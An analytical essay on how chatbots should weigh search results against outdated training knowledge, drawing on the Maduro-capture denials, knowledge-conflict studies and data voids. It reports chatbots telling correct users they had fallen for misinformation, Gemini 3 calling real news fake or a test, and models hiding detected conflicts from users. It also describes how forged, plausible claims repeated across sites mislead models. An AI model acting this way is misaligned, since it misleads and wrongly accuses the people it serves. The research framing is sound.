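The prior is the easiest number to get wrong. Suppose an elderly statesman has a 6% chance of dying in any one year, and a page with a likelihood ratio of 50 reports his death. A reader who has followed the news every day knows he was alive yesterday, so that reader's prior that he has died since is about 1 in 6,000. The page raises it to less than 1%.

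A model has no such knowledge. If its cutoff was six months ago, the chance that the statesman has died since is about 3%, and the same page raises it to about 61%. If the cutoff was eighteen months ago, the page raises the chance to about 83%. The model should count every day on which he could have died without the model learning of it.

If the page gives a date, a death on that particular day is very improbable, but so is a false report naming that day, and the two effects roughly cancel, as in the lottery. They don't cancel if hoaxers usually claim that the death has just happened. Many other pages should also mention a death from months ago, so if a search finds only one, the chatbot should give that page less weight than its ratio of 50 implies.

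The same reasoning applies to surprises in general. Suppose a thousand independent events each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. Any one of them would be a surprise, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will happen. A model that has been in use for a year is likely to find several events in the news that it would have rated very unlikely.

### What the user's question shows

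The user's question is also evidence, and the chatbot has it before searching. People are far more likely to ask why a president has been captured if one has been. If such a question has a likelihood ratio of 20, another invented figure, it raises the odds from 1:10,000 to 1:500. Those odds are far too low to believe the claim, but a search takes little time, and a 1 in 500 chance of missing a war justifies one. Adding the anonymous page, with its ratio of 50, would raise the probability to about 9%. That is too high if the same page prompted the user's question, because the chatbot would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

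Questions are less reliable about details. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested chatbots on BBC news stories in February 2026. Some questions described real events with one detail changed. One credited a figure of 53% to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, when the article credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform. The four chatbots given these altered questions had answered between 88% and 96% of ordinary questions correctly. On the altered ones, Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 fell to 19%, which is close to chance. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, which was best at noticing it, still accepted it 20% of the time.

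Suzgun and colleagues designed these questions to mislead, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users cause such errors. But they do show why a chatbot should give a question more weight as evidence that an event happened than as evidence of its details. Someone who asks about an avalanche at Lake Tahoe has probably heard of a real avalanche, but may easily have confused the victims with the survivors. The chatbot should look up the event and check the details in the question against what it finds.

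### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, a search product that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the test at length.

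ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It said that Maduro was still in power and that the user had probably confused real events with sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Perplexity answered that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that Maduro remained president as of late 2025. It attributed claims to the contrary to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Gemini got it right, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted the same day in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* (2026). Two days later, Maduro was in New York for an appearance in federal court (Sullivan, 2026, *Trump says U.S. used ‘discombobulator’ weapon in Maduro raid*).

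Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed, in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center concluded that the wrong answers came from inconsistent decisions about when to search. Live search costs money and takes time, so companies use automated systems to decide which questions need it, and they don't disclose how those systems work.

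Marcus blamed the models themselves, calling them stuck in the past and poor at handling novelty. When he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired did, it answered correctly, which he took as a sign that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. Both accounts could be partly right, because a patch might make the system search when asked about Venezuela. But a training cutoff alone can't explain why two products failed, because Claude and Gemini also run on models with cutoffs and answered correctly that morning.

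The Tow Center's diagnosis is better, though it is an inference from outside. The retest shows that a search was enough to correct ChatGPT on 5 January, but only OpenAI's records could show whether ChatGPT ran one on 3 January.

Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud". According to CJR, something about the wording or context led the system to spend less computing power on the question, so the answer may have relied on old data. Dwyer didn't explain what triggered the flag. If it was the strangeness of the question, the system should have spent more computing power, because old data is most likely to mislead when a question about current events seems strange.

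Both denials also went beyond what the chatbots could have known. A chatbot that hasn't searched can't tell whether credible reports exist, since its memory would contain none whether or not the raid had happened. Anthropic's later rule that Claude should neither confirm nor deny recent events in conversations without search would have prevented this error. The capture was also not that improbable beforehand, and in Hume's terms it was unusual but not a miracle. The US had charged Maduro with drug trafficking in 2020 and offered a reward for information leading to his arrest, and it had invaded Panama in 1989 and put that country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, on trial.

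Two chatbots told the users that they had fallen for misinformation, although the users were right. The Tow Center considered this worse than a plain mistake, because such an answer may persuade people that someone has manipulated them. It called the chatbots' failure to search a product defect.

A chatbot that did search would have found some false material alongside the true reports. According to EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026), several widely shared pictures of Maduro under guard were fakes, some of them made with Google's AI tools. At that point the White House had confirmed the capture but released no official pictures of him in custody. The fakes didn't show that the capture had happened, but they were hardly evidence against it either, since forgers quickly make pictures of real news events. A chatbot that rejected the whole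 story because it found a fake picture would have made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

### Models that see the evidence and refuse it

ChatGPT probably made its error on 3 January because it didn't search, so an instruction to trust search results couldn't have prevented it. Such an instruction matters when a chatbot finds the evidence but rejects it, which happens less often.

On 17 November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was trying Google's Gemini 3 through early access. The model's training data ran only through 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. Gemini 3 replied that he was trying to trick it and that the material was AI-generated, and it listed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then discovered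 that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. When he turned it on, the model found the same news itself, accepted the date and apologised.

The model had some reason to treat pasted material with more caution than its own search results, because a user can paste anything. But its prior was wrong. Companies release models months after their training data ends, and people go on using them for a year or more, so a model should assign a high probability to the last year in its data being over. Karpathy's date therefore didn't require extraordinary evidence. The model apparently found "giveaways" in genuine images because it had already classified them as fake. It then used those supposed flaws as further evidence that the images were fake.

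Microsoft's Copilot made a similar mistake in the spring of 2026. In *Gaslit by AI*, Mendelson (2026) describes asking it about the reported indictment of James Comey, the former FBI director. Copilot denied the indictment because every major outlet would be covering such a story, but it hadn't checked whether they were. When Mendelson pasted in articles from those outlets, Copilot called them fake. When he mentioned that MSNOW had covered the story, Copilot replied that no such network existed. MSNOW is the new name of MSNBC. A model's knowledge of who publishes the news also has an end date, so an unfamiliar name is weak evidence against a source.

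In these two cases the evidence came from the user, but *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes a model that doubted its own search results. When asked in February 2026 who led the Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro found results that had 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. According to the summary of its reasoning, it took these details as signs of "alternate reality or satire". Asked about the leading language models, it called GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 fictional. On another question, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it.

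Even so, Gemini nearly always gave a reasonable answer. For example, it named Pete Hegseth as Secretary of War without a hint of satire. If believing a result means writing as though it were true, Gemini did believe its results, and a policy like Anthropic's would have changed little in its answers. The author objected to the time and computing the model spent building elaborate hypotheses. A model that mistakes the news for a test may also answer as it thinks the test requires. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* gives a related example, in which the model edited a nonfiction newsletter about recent events while treating it as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025.

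Gemini made an error about probability in its reasoning. It seemed to find the results less believable with each surprising detail, as though a second Trump term, Vice President Vance and GPT-5.2 were independent, unlikely events. But these surprises share a cause, the passage of time. Vance is vice president because Trump was elected, and the new models come from another year of work at the AI companies. Once a model accepts the date, most of the other details are no longer surprising, and a page from 2026 with nothing new in it would be more suspicious.

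One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether Google's efforts to protect Gemini against planted instructions had made it suspicious of strange material in general, which is plausible but untested. Another proposed teaching models during training that search results will one day surprise them as much as the news would surprise someone who had spent months in a cave.

### How often refusal happens

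Anecdotes like these tend to spread because they are funny, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Suzgun and colleagues got a better estimate from their main test, in which six chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about news that was typically less than a day old. Of the 1,497 errors, 38.8% came from failing to find relevant material and 32.7% from using a different source with different details. In only 8.2% did the chatbot override the evidence it had retrieved with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs.

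Overrides made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and no more than 10% of any other system's, which fits the stories about its disbelief. But Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the most accurate systems, so overrides caused errors in only about one in 75 of its answers, compared with about one in 100 for the six systems together. The categories are rough, because the three language models that sorted the errors agreed unanimously on just over half of them. Some overrides were mundane, such as replacing a newspaper's rounded distance with a more exact one.

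Chatbots can also fail to read what they find, a more ordinary problem than failing to search or failing to believe the results. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, including job changes, deaths, football transfers and drug warnings. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with OpenAI's own search tool. Luna searched every time it had the tool, so the failure behind the Maduro case never occurred. But in 53.6% of cases it opened no page and answered from the snippets alone.

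In one case, Luna was given the date, 8 August 2026, and asked whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna searched PayPal's site for Chriss's name and the job title, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, citing an old article from the company. Searching for a former chief executive by name tends to return pages from his time in office, so Luna needed to check the article's date. An instruction to believe search results would, if anything, have encouraged the mistake.

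With search, Luna still answered 93.5% of open questions correctly overall, excluding those it declined. Across seven model set-ups given the same stored search results, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. That gap alone doesn't prove that opening pages helps, because models may open pages more often for easier questions.

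Walters and colleagues also tested whether models endorse outdated claims because they haven't read the right page or because they disregard what it says. They gave three smaller models outdated claims about which clubs 50 athletes played for. When the models had to find the right Wikipedia page among the search results, Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 claims and gpt-oss-20b endorsed 11 of 47. When the researchers put the page directly into the prompt, Gemma endorsed none and gpt-oss-20b endorsed one. Those two models' errors therefore came almost entirely from not reading the page.

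Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the three, improved only from 16 errors in 49 to 8. It had the current page in its prompt and still repeated the old claim about one time in six. To see why, the researchers gave the models a fact sheet naming the old club, followed by the athlete's current page, and measured how strongly each layer of the network favoured each club. In Qwen's failures, the page had some influence, since the new club led in some of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it just before the answer.

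## How models choose between memory and retrieved text

Walters and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B sometimes named an athlete's old club even when the current page was in its prompt. In most experiments on knowledge conflicts, however, models follow the text in the prompt, often even when that text is false and their memory is correct. A developer who tells a model to treat search results as true is therefore probably strengthening a tendency the model already has.

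### Staging a conflict

Researchers usually create a knowledge conflict on purpose. They ask a model a question without giving it any documents and record its answer. Then they ask again with a passage that supports a different answer, and count how often the model gives each answer.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added several checks to this method. A model that named Paris as the capital of the Kingdom of France also had to write a paragraph of background supporting that answer. ChatGPT then wrote an equally fluent paragraph supporting Néma, a town in Mauritania, which cited a royal palace and a mention on the French government's website. Another program checked that each paragraph supported its answer. The researchers also showed each model its own paragraph and dropped the question if the model changed its answer, since it had probably been guessing.

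Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, defined two rates for such experiments:

stubborn rate = P(correct answer | memory right, passage false)

persuasion rate = P(correct answer | memory wrong, passage true)

The stubborn rate is how often a model keeps a correct answer after reading a false passage. The persuasion rate is how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a true one. Despite the name, a high stubborn rate is good. A low stubborn rate is a sign that the model accepts passages too readily, and a low persuasion rate is a sign that it has overcorrected and rejects them too readily. A model that accepted every passage would have a stubborn rate of 0% and a persuasion rate of 100%, and one that ignored every passage would have the reverse.

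Zhao and colleagues tested six models in ten languages. On PopQA, a set of simple questions about people, places and creative works, the average stubborn rate was 13.4% and the average persuasion rate was 81.0%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, the stubborn rate was 28.4% and the persuasion rate was about 85%.

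These figures allow a rough check of whether the models could tell true passages from false ones. On StrategyQA, they followed about 85% of the true passages and 72% of the false ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. On PopQA, they showed no sign of this ability. They accepted 81% of the true passages and gave up a correct answer after reading 87% of the false ones, though they didn't always switch to the answer in the passage.

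But the models had little opportunity to do better. The researchers prompted them to answer from the passage and switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some of them can do before answering. Three of the six models were also small, with about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Some larger models did better in an earlier test, *ClashEval* (2024). When only the passage was right, Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed it about 90% of the time. When only the model's memory was right, Claude Opus followed the false passage 31% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. A model that simply trusted passages less would also have rejected more of the true ones, so Claude Opus was better at telling true passages from false ones. The makers of both models have since replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence about today's Claude or ChatGPT. But they show that a model can reject most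 false passages while still following most true ones.

### Why the early results seemed to disagree

The first well-known experiments suggested that models relied too much on memory. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

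The main models were versions of T5, an early language model from Google, trained further on questions and passages. Models trained on ordinary search queries gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, while those trained on questions about news articles gave it up to 75% of the time. Larger versions relied on memory more than smaller ones.

Two years later, Xie and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When ChatGPT was given only a fluent passage that contradicted its own answer, it kept its answer in 3.7% of the PopQA cases where it chose either that answer or the passage's. GPT-4 kept its answer in 8.9% and Google's PaLM 2 in 15.8%. Not all of the switches were mistakes, because the test included questions the models had first answered wrongly.

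*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares the first study, where models ignored the passage about 47% of the time, with the second, where they followed it about 96% of the time. The 47% is Jeripity Venkata's own summary; Longpre and colleagues reported a wide range. The paper gives the gap as 49 percentage points, but this subtracts a rate of ignoring from a rate of following. If models ignored 47% of passages, they followed at most 53%, so the gap is at least 43 points, which is still large enough to need an explanation.

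Jeripity Venkata attributes this to differences in the passages' coherence. Swapping a name leaves clues to the original answer in the surrounding text. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the altered sentence makes London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington. A passage written from scratch to support the false answer has no such clues.

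Jeripity Venkata drew this conclusion by comparing studies and didn't vary coherence directly. The two studies also used different models, T5 and ChatGPT, which could account for the difference. The best evidence for the explanation comes from Xie and colleagues, who had already tried both kinds of passage on the same models. Those models mostly kept their own answers when the researchers swapped names, but gave up their answers when the passage was fluent.

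Trusting retrieved text by default still means rejecting a passage when there is a specific reason to doubt it, such as a claim that the Washington Monument is in London. The early models that rejected such passages therefore look less resistant to retrieved text.

How much a model relies on retrieved text also depends partly on its training. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 ignored passages more often if its training passages had been less relevant to the questions. When they added altered passages to the training data, the model almost stopped answering from memory. A new model may therefore behave differently from an older one of the same size.

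### When the instructions choose the source

Jeripity Venkata argued that different things matter in three situations. If the model is given only a passage, the quality of the passage matters most. If the model could also answer from memory, it matters how well the model knows the fact. If the user says which source to use, that instruction matters more than anything else.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata put a one-sentence false claim, such as the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 PopQA questions. In a second version, the model answered the question first and was then shown the claim as coming from a new source that disagreed. In a third version, which used 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata warned the model that the document might contain errors and told it to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

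| Model | Claim alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

In the second version, the subject's fame made a clear difference for most models. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 94.6% of questions about the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about the best known.

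The first column overstates how gullible these models are. Without the claim, Claude had answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 only 62%, so in many cases the false claim replaced an answer that was already wrong. The models also seem to have thought the user wanted them to assume the claim, since it was a bare statement placed just before the question. That would explain the last column, where Claude and GPT-5.5 saw the same claim but nearly always avoided the false answer once the prompt told them to rely on their own knowledge.

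The wording of a system prompt could therefore greatly affect how much a chatbot trusts its search results. Jeripity Venkata used no system prompt, and the instruction in the third version was much blunter than Anthropic's request to be "appropriately skeptical" on some topics. The effect of Anthropic's wording is still unknown.

### What makes a passage persuasive

Models reject absurd claims much more often than plausible ones. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the live web for answers to 418 factual questions, but rewrote the search results to include a false answer before the models saw them. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, the invented one was "Teslan Fengrave", and the unrelated one was the number 11. On average, models repeated 68.0% of the plausible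 answers, 36.9% of the invented ones and 12.6% of the unrelated ones.

A forger who wants to fool a chatbot would therefore do best with a claim that is nearly right, which is also the hardest kind for users to notice. A user who asks who the German chancellor is would reject a number as the answer but may well accept Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) covers disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, for which real web pages give conflicting answers. The models of the time favoured pages that were closely relevant to the question, while scientific references and a confident tone made little difference or even counted slightly against a page. This is a weakness because it is easier to write a page that closely matches a common question than to support one with good references. It also makes search engine optimization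 more dangerous, since a page written to match a query may both rank higher and persuade the model more.

The number of passages also matters. When Xie and colleagues showed ChatGPT one passage supporting its original answer and one against, it kept the answer 43% of the time. It kept the answer 30% of the time with one passage for and two against, and 86% with two for and one against. Going with the majority is reasonable if the passages come from independent sources. But ChatGPT had written many of these passages itself, so a second passage often didn't corroborate the first, and the models apparently counted it anyway. A forger could exploit this by publishing the same false claim on several sites.

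In the same experiment, GPT-4 kept its answer only 8.9% of the time when it saw only evidence against it, but 65% of the time when it also saw one passage in favour. Xie and colleagues called this confirmation bias and found that it was stronger for well-known subjects. If a false page appears among a chatbot's search results, a single accurate page may be enough to protect a correct answer. But a single old page may also lead a model to keep an outdated answer.

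Even the order of the passages changed some answers. PaLM 2 kept its original answer 39% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 72% when that passage came second, while GPT-4 hardly changed. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. The effects may be weaker in newer models, but developers shouldn't assume they are gone, because search results always reach a model in some order.

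### Confidence under false context

A user who sees a hedged answer can check it, so false passages do more harm if they also make a model sound sure. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to answer from. The 100 questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Without any passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama answered 49.

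Yigit-Sert then asked the questions again with three passages in the prompt. The accurate passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama wrote the false ones in the style of an encyclopedia. The table shows how often the models failed to give the correct answer to questions they had answered correctly from memory.

| False passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
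| 2 of 3 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| All 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o and Llama both lost more than half of their correct answers when they were given only false passages. One model, for example, raised its estimate of the number of neurons in a human brain from 86 billion to 97 billion. But the models also lost about four in ten correct answers when every passage came from Wikipedia. Compared with that baseline, GPT-4o lost another 14 of its 74 correct answers, or 19 percentage points, when given three false passages, and Llama lost about 15 points. Much of the loss came from adding passages at all, perhaps because a search program had picked them and some didn't contain the answer.

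Yigit-Sert also rated the wording of each wrong answer by hand, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. For both models, wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three accurate ones. Since the scale ends at 2, wrong answers given with accurate passages averaged at most about 0.4, so most must have been hedged. Some may have said only that the passages didn't settle the question, because Yigit-Sert counted any response without the correct fact as wrong. The false passages gave the models something definite to repeat where their answers would otherwise have been vague. This is bad for users, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the passages made the models state the same mistakes more definitely.

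The wording of an answer is also different from the probability that the model assigns to it. Longpre and colleagues measured that probability in T5 and found it was lower with the altered passage than with the original in 64% to 74% of cases, depending on the questions. T5 was thus often less certain when a passage conflicted with what it had learned, even if its answer didn't show this.

Newer models also detect more conflicts than they report. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro with false documents written for the study on health, psychology and economics. All five models could reliably answer the questions from memory. In multiple-choice tests, the models usually chose the document's false answer, and only about a third of their responses pointed out the conflict. They did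 much better on an older test with blatantly false claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often.

Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat products often hide, than in their explanations to the user. Claude mentioned it more often in its explanations. When a model told the user about the conflict, it was much more likely to keep its correct answer.

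Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from one of the false documents. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, whereas Claude refused more often. All five models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The models themselves had rated the claims' plausibility, so this may partly mean that a model flags what it finds implausible. Either way, users get few warnings about the most plausible false claims, where they need them most.

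Warnings were even rarer when models searched for themselves. When a model repeated a false search result or a false calculation, Yang and colleagues found a warning in only 4.2% of final answers. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave most of these warnings, and without it the share was 1.5%. After false search results, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning, but never in the answers that followed.

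### Newer models and search agents

Most of the 14 models that Yang and colleagues tested were smaller or cheaper than the best available, so the team also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These four models repeated about half of the plausible false answers. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they repeated the false answer 33% to 40% of the time, compared with 56.4% for the original 14. Newer models may do better, but nobody has published the same test on them.

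The original 14 models could be persuaded to drop correct answers even about facts that never change. All of them knew that the dog Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that went into space on an earlier American rocket without reaching orbit. Like the date of the US Constitution, this answer can't have changed since training, so the models should have been much harder to persuade about Laika than about the chancellor. Anthropic's rule against searching for settled facts therefore protects models, because a model that doesn't search can't be misled by a false search result.

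These rates don't estimate the chance that a commercial chatbot will repeat a false claim. Yang and colleagues chose one false answer for each question and rewrote the results to fit it, so searching again would probably have turned up the same error. On the real web, a forger seldom controls every result. Following the results can even be reasonable when they all agree and the fact may have changed. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use by placing credible-looking but misleading documents among an agent's normal sources. These documents could still lead the agent to a false conclusion.

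Experiments that paste a passage into the prompt are a fair guide to what models do with search results. Yang and colleagues tested six models, which repeated false information 75% of the time when it came from a search, 77% when it came from the user and 83% when it came from a passage labelled as context. The source mattered much more for calculations. The models accepted 40% of the wrong results from a program they had run, but only 2% of the same results when the user supplied them. A model's caution in one setting therefore doesn't always carry over to another.

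A search agent, a model that searches and opens pages over many steps, may also have to correct its own earlier answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected questions that four models had answered wrongly from memory. They put each wrong answer back into the conversation as the model's earlier reply and supplied passages containing the right answer. All four models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and none was a commercial chatbot.

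Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b corrected themselves almost every time, repeating the earlier wrong reply in 3% of cases or fewer even when it sounded confident. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano repeated it in 27.5%. Its accuracy fell from 73.2% without the earlier reply to 57.2% with it, and to 40.3% when a user insisted that the wrong answer was right. An insistent user also lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b from 94.9% to 82.4%, but the model declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

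The passages helped much less when the agents had to find them. Pagadala and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 and Nemotron on about 25 questions each. A page containing the answer was at the top of the first search results, but the agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in fewer than half of the runs. GPT-5.6 Luna also failed to open a page when it confirmed PayPal's former chief executive. In a separate test on 100 questions, showing 20 results per search instead of five turned up more of the right pages but barely changed accuracy.

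Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked much better. Compared with a passage that didn't settle the question, it raised accuracy by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. In 19 of 51 runs, though, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer, even though it had the evidence from the start. Qwen3.5 already accepted nearly every correct passage it received, so it would probably gain more from being told to open its search results than from being told to accept them.

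## Topics where results deserve more doubt

Anthropic wants Claude to doubt search results more on some topics than on others. Anthropic's list of these topics also appears in Adversa AI's *Claude 4.5 original system prompt* (2026), a copy of the instructions Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given in February 2026.

Doubting a whole topic lowers trust in good pages along with bad ones. It is still useful because a chatbot often knows more about a subject than about the site it is reading. If most pages about a miracle diet are wrong, a chatbot has reason to doubt an unfamiliar site's claims about the diet, but hardly any reason to doubt a medical journal's.

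### Unreliable results and costly mistakes

A topic can deserve extra caution because its search results are less reliable than usual, or because mistakes about it do more harm. A topic can have one problem without the other. Sites that review mattresses often earn a commission on each sale, so their advice is unreliable, but a bad choice costs the user only a few hundred dollars. Results on the maximum dose of a common painkiller come mostly from hospitals and health services and are usually right, but a mistake could kill someone.

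When search results on a topic are unreliable, each page is weaker evidence. Its likelihood ratio is closer to 1, so it should change the chatbot's probability estimate less. When mistakes on a topic would be harmful, the pages are not necessarily less reliable, but the chatbot should require a higher probability before stating a claim as fact. A chatbot that confused these cases might warn a user not to trust a hospital's website when it only needed to check a dose listed there against a second page.

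Anthropic's examples of topics that deserve more doubt are all ones where search results are unreliable. They don't include drug doses, tax deadlines or evacuation routes, although a wrong answer about any of these could do serious harm.

A murder suspect's name deserves caution in the first hours after a killing, because most names that circulate that early are guesses, and repeating a wrong one can ruin an innocent person's life. That person isn't in the conversation and can't correct the chatbot.

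### How unreliable pages reach the top

A search engine can't check most of the claims on the pages it ranks. Instead, it relies on signals such as a page's title and text, the wording of links to the page, and how earlier users behaved (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018, *Data Voids*). Michael Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and danah boyd was a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society.

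Search engine optimization improves those signals. Much of it is harmless, as when a museum puts "opening hours" in a page title. But it can raise a page's rank without making the page more accurate, and a high rank is valuable, since fewer than 3% of queries on Bing led anyone to look at the second page of results. Claude receives only the top ten results, so it is in much the same position as users who stop at the first page.

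When many companies compete for the top ten search results, as they do for mattresses, all ten pages may earn money from sales. If they do, their agreement that a mattress is excellent is weak evidence, even if none of them copied another.

Unreliable pages can also rank high when few reliable pages exist for a search query. Such a query is called a data void. Golebiewski and boyd gave the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a query about a Texas town of roughly 500 people. The first page of results consisted mostly of automatically generated pages about weather, property and local businesses. Anyone could have reached that page with a new website and a little search optimization.

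Some people deliberately create search phrases that few other websites use, then steer others towards them. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had once typed "black on white crime" into Google and that the first site he found belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Few websites outside white supremacist circles used that phrase, so their pages had little competition. After the murders, press coverage brought other pages into the results, and white nationalists moved to another phrase.

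A chatbot has an advantage here because it writes its own search queries. If a user asks about murder using a loaded phrase, the chatbot can search for official homicide statistics instead. Searching for the phrase itself would lead to a data void, where reliable results are scarce.

News events also create data voids. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people who had never heard of the town suddenly searched for it. Before reliable pages existed, activists on Twitter and Reddit linked the town and the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement. Newsweek then ran a headline reporting that far-right media had blamed Antifa, but search pages cut it off after "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders". A chatbot that answers from snippets, as GPT-5.6 Luna often did, could wrongly conclude from the shortened headline that Antifa was responsible.

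Golebiewski and boyd added other kinds of data void in a later version of *Data Voids*. Manipulators can coin a term, fill the results for it, and wait for the press to use it. Members of conspiracy forums called the survivors and parents of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting "crisis actors", and six years later the phrase reached national news after another shooting (Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, 2019). Manipulators can also take over outdated terms that reliable writers no longer use, because search engines favour fresh pages. Claude's preference for recent sources could make this worse.

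Anthropic's list covers crowded, lucrative topics fairly well, but a data void can occur on any subject, including a small town that nobody would think to list. A chatbot therefore has to recognise a void from the search results. It should suspect one if it finds only a few pages, all recent and from unfamiliar sites, and they repeat the same unusual phrase.

The chatbot can then tell the user that it found too little reliable information. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalled a time when search engines never did this, because their designers wanted them to return something for every query.

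### Two meanings of "conspiracy theory"

The philosopher M R. X. Dentith defends a neutral definition of a conspiracy theory as any theory that two or more people worked together in secret towards some end. The pejorative sense covers only theories with some fault that makes them implausible or irrational to believe.

Dentith pointed out in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* that, under the neutral definition, every serious account of the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a conspiracy theory. Al-Qaeda planned the attacks in secret, so the accepted account qualifies as much as the claim that the US government was responsible. Charles Pigden, another philosopher, argued that everyone who knows some history is therefore a conspiracy theorist.

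Anthropic must mean "conspiracy theory" in the pejorative sense of an unfounded theory. Otherwise Claude would have to be more sceptical of reports about price-fixing cartels, spy rings and organised crime, which all involve secret cooperation. But a chatbot can't always tell whether a theory is unfounded before looking at the evidence.

*When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* defines a "contrarian conspiracy theory" as a theory about a conspiracy that conflicts with what a reliable source has reported. This definition is easier to apply because a chatbot can look for such a conflict without first deciding who is right, although it still has to decide which sources are reliable.

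### Suspicion of the whole class

Philosophers disagree about whether conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class. Generalists think they do, while particularists think each theory should be judged on its own evidence.

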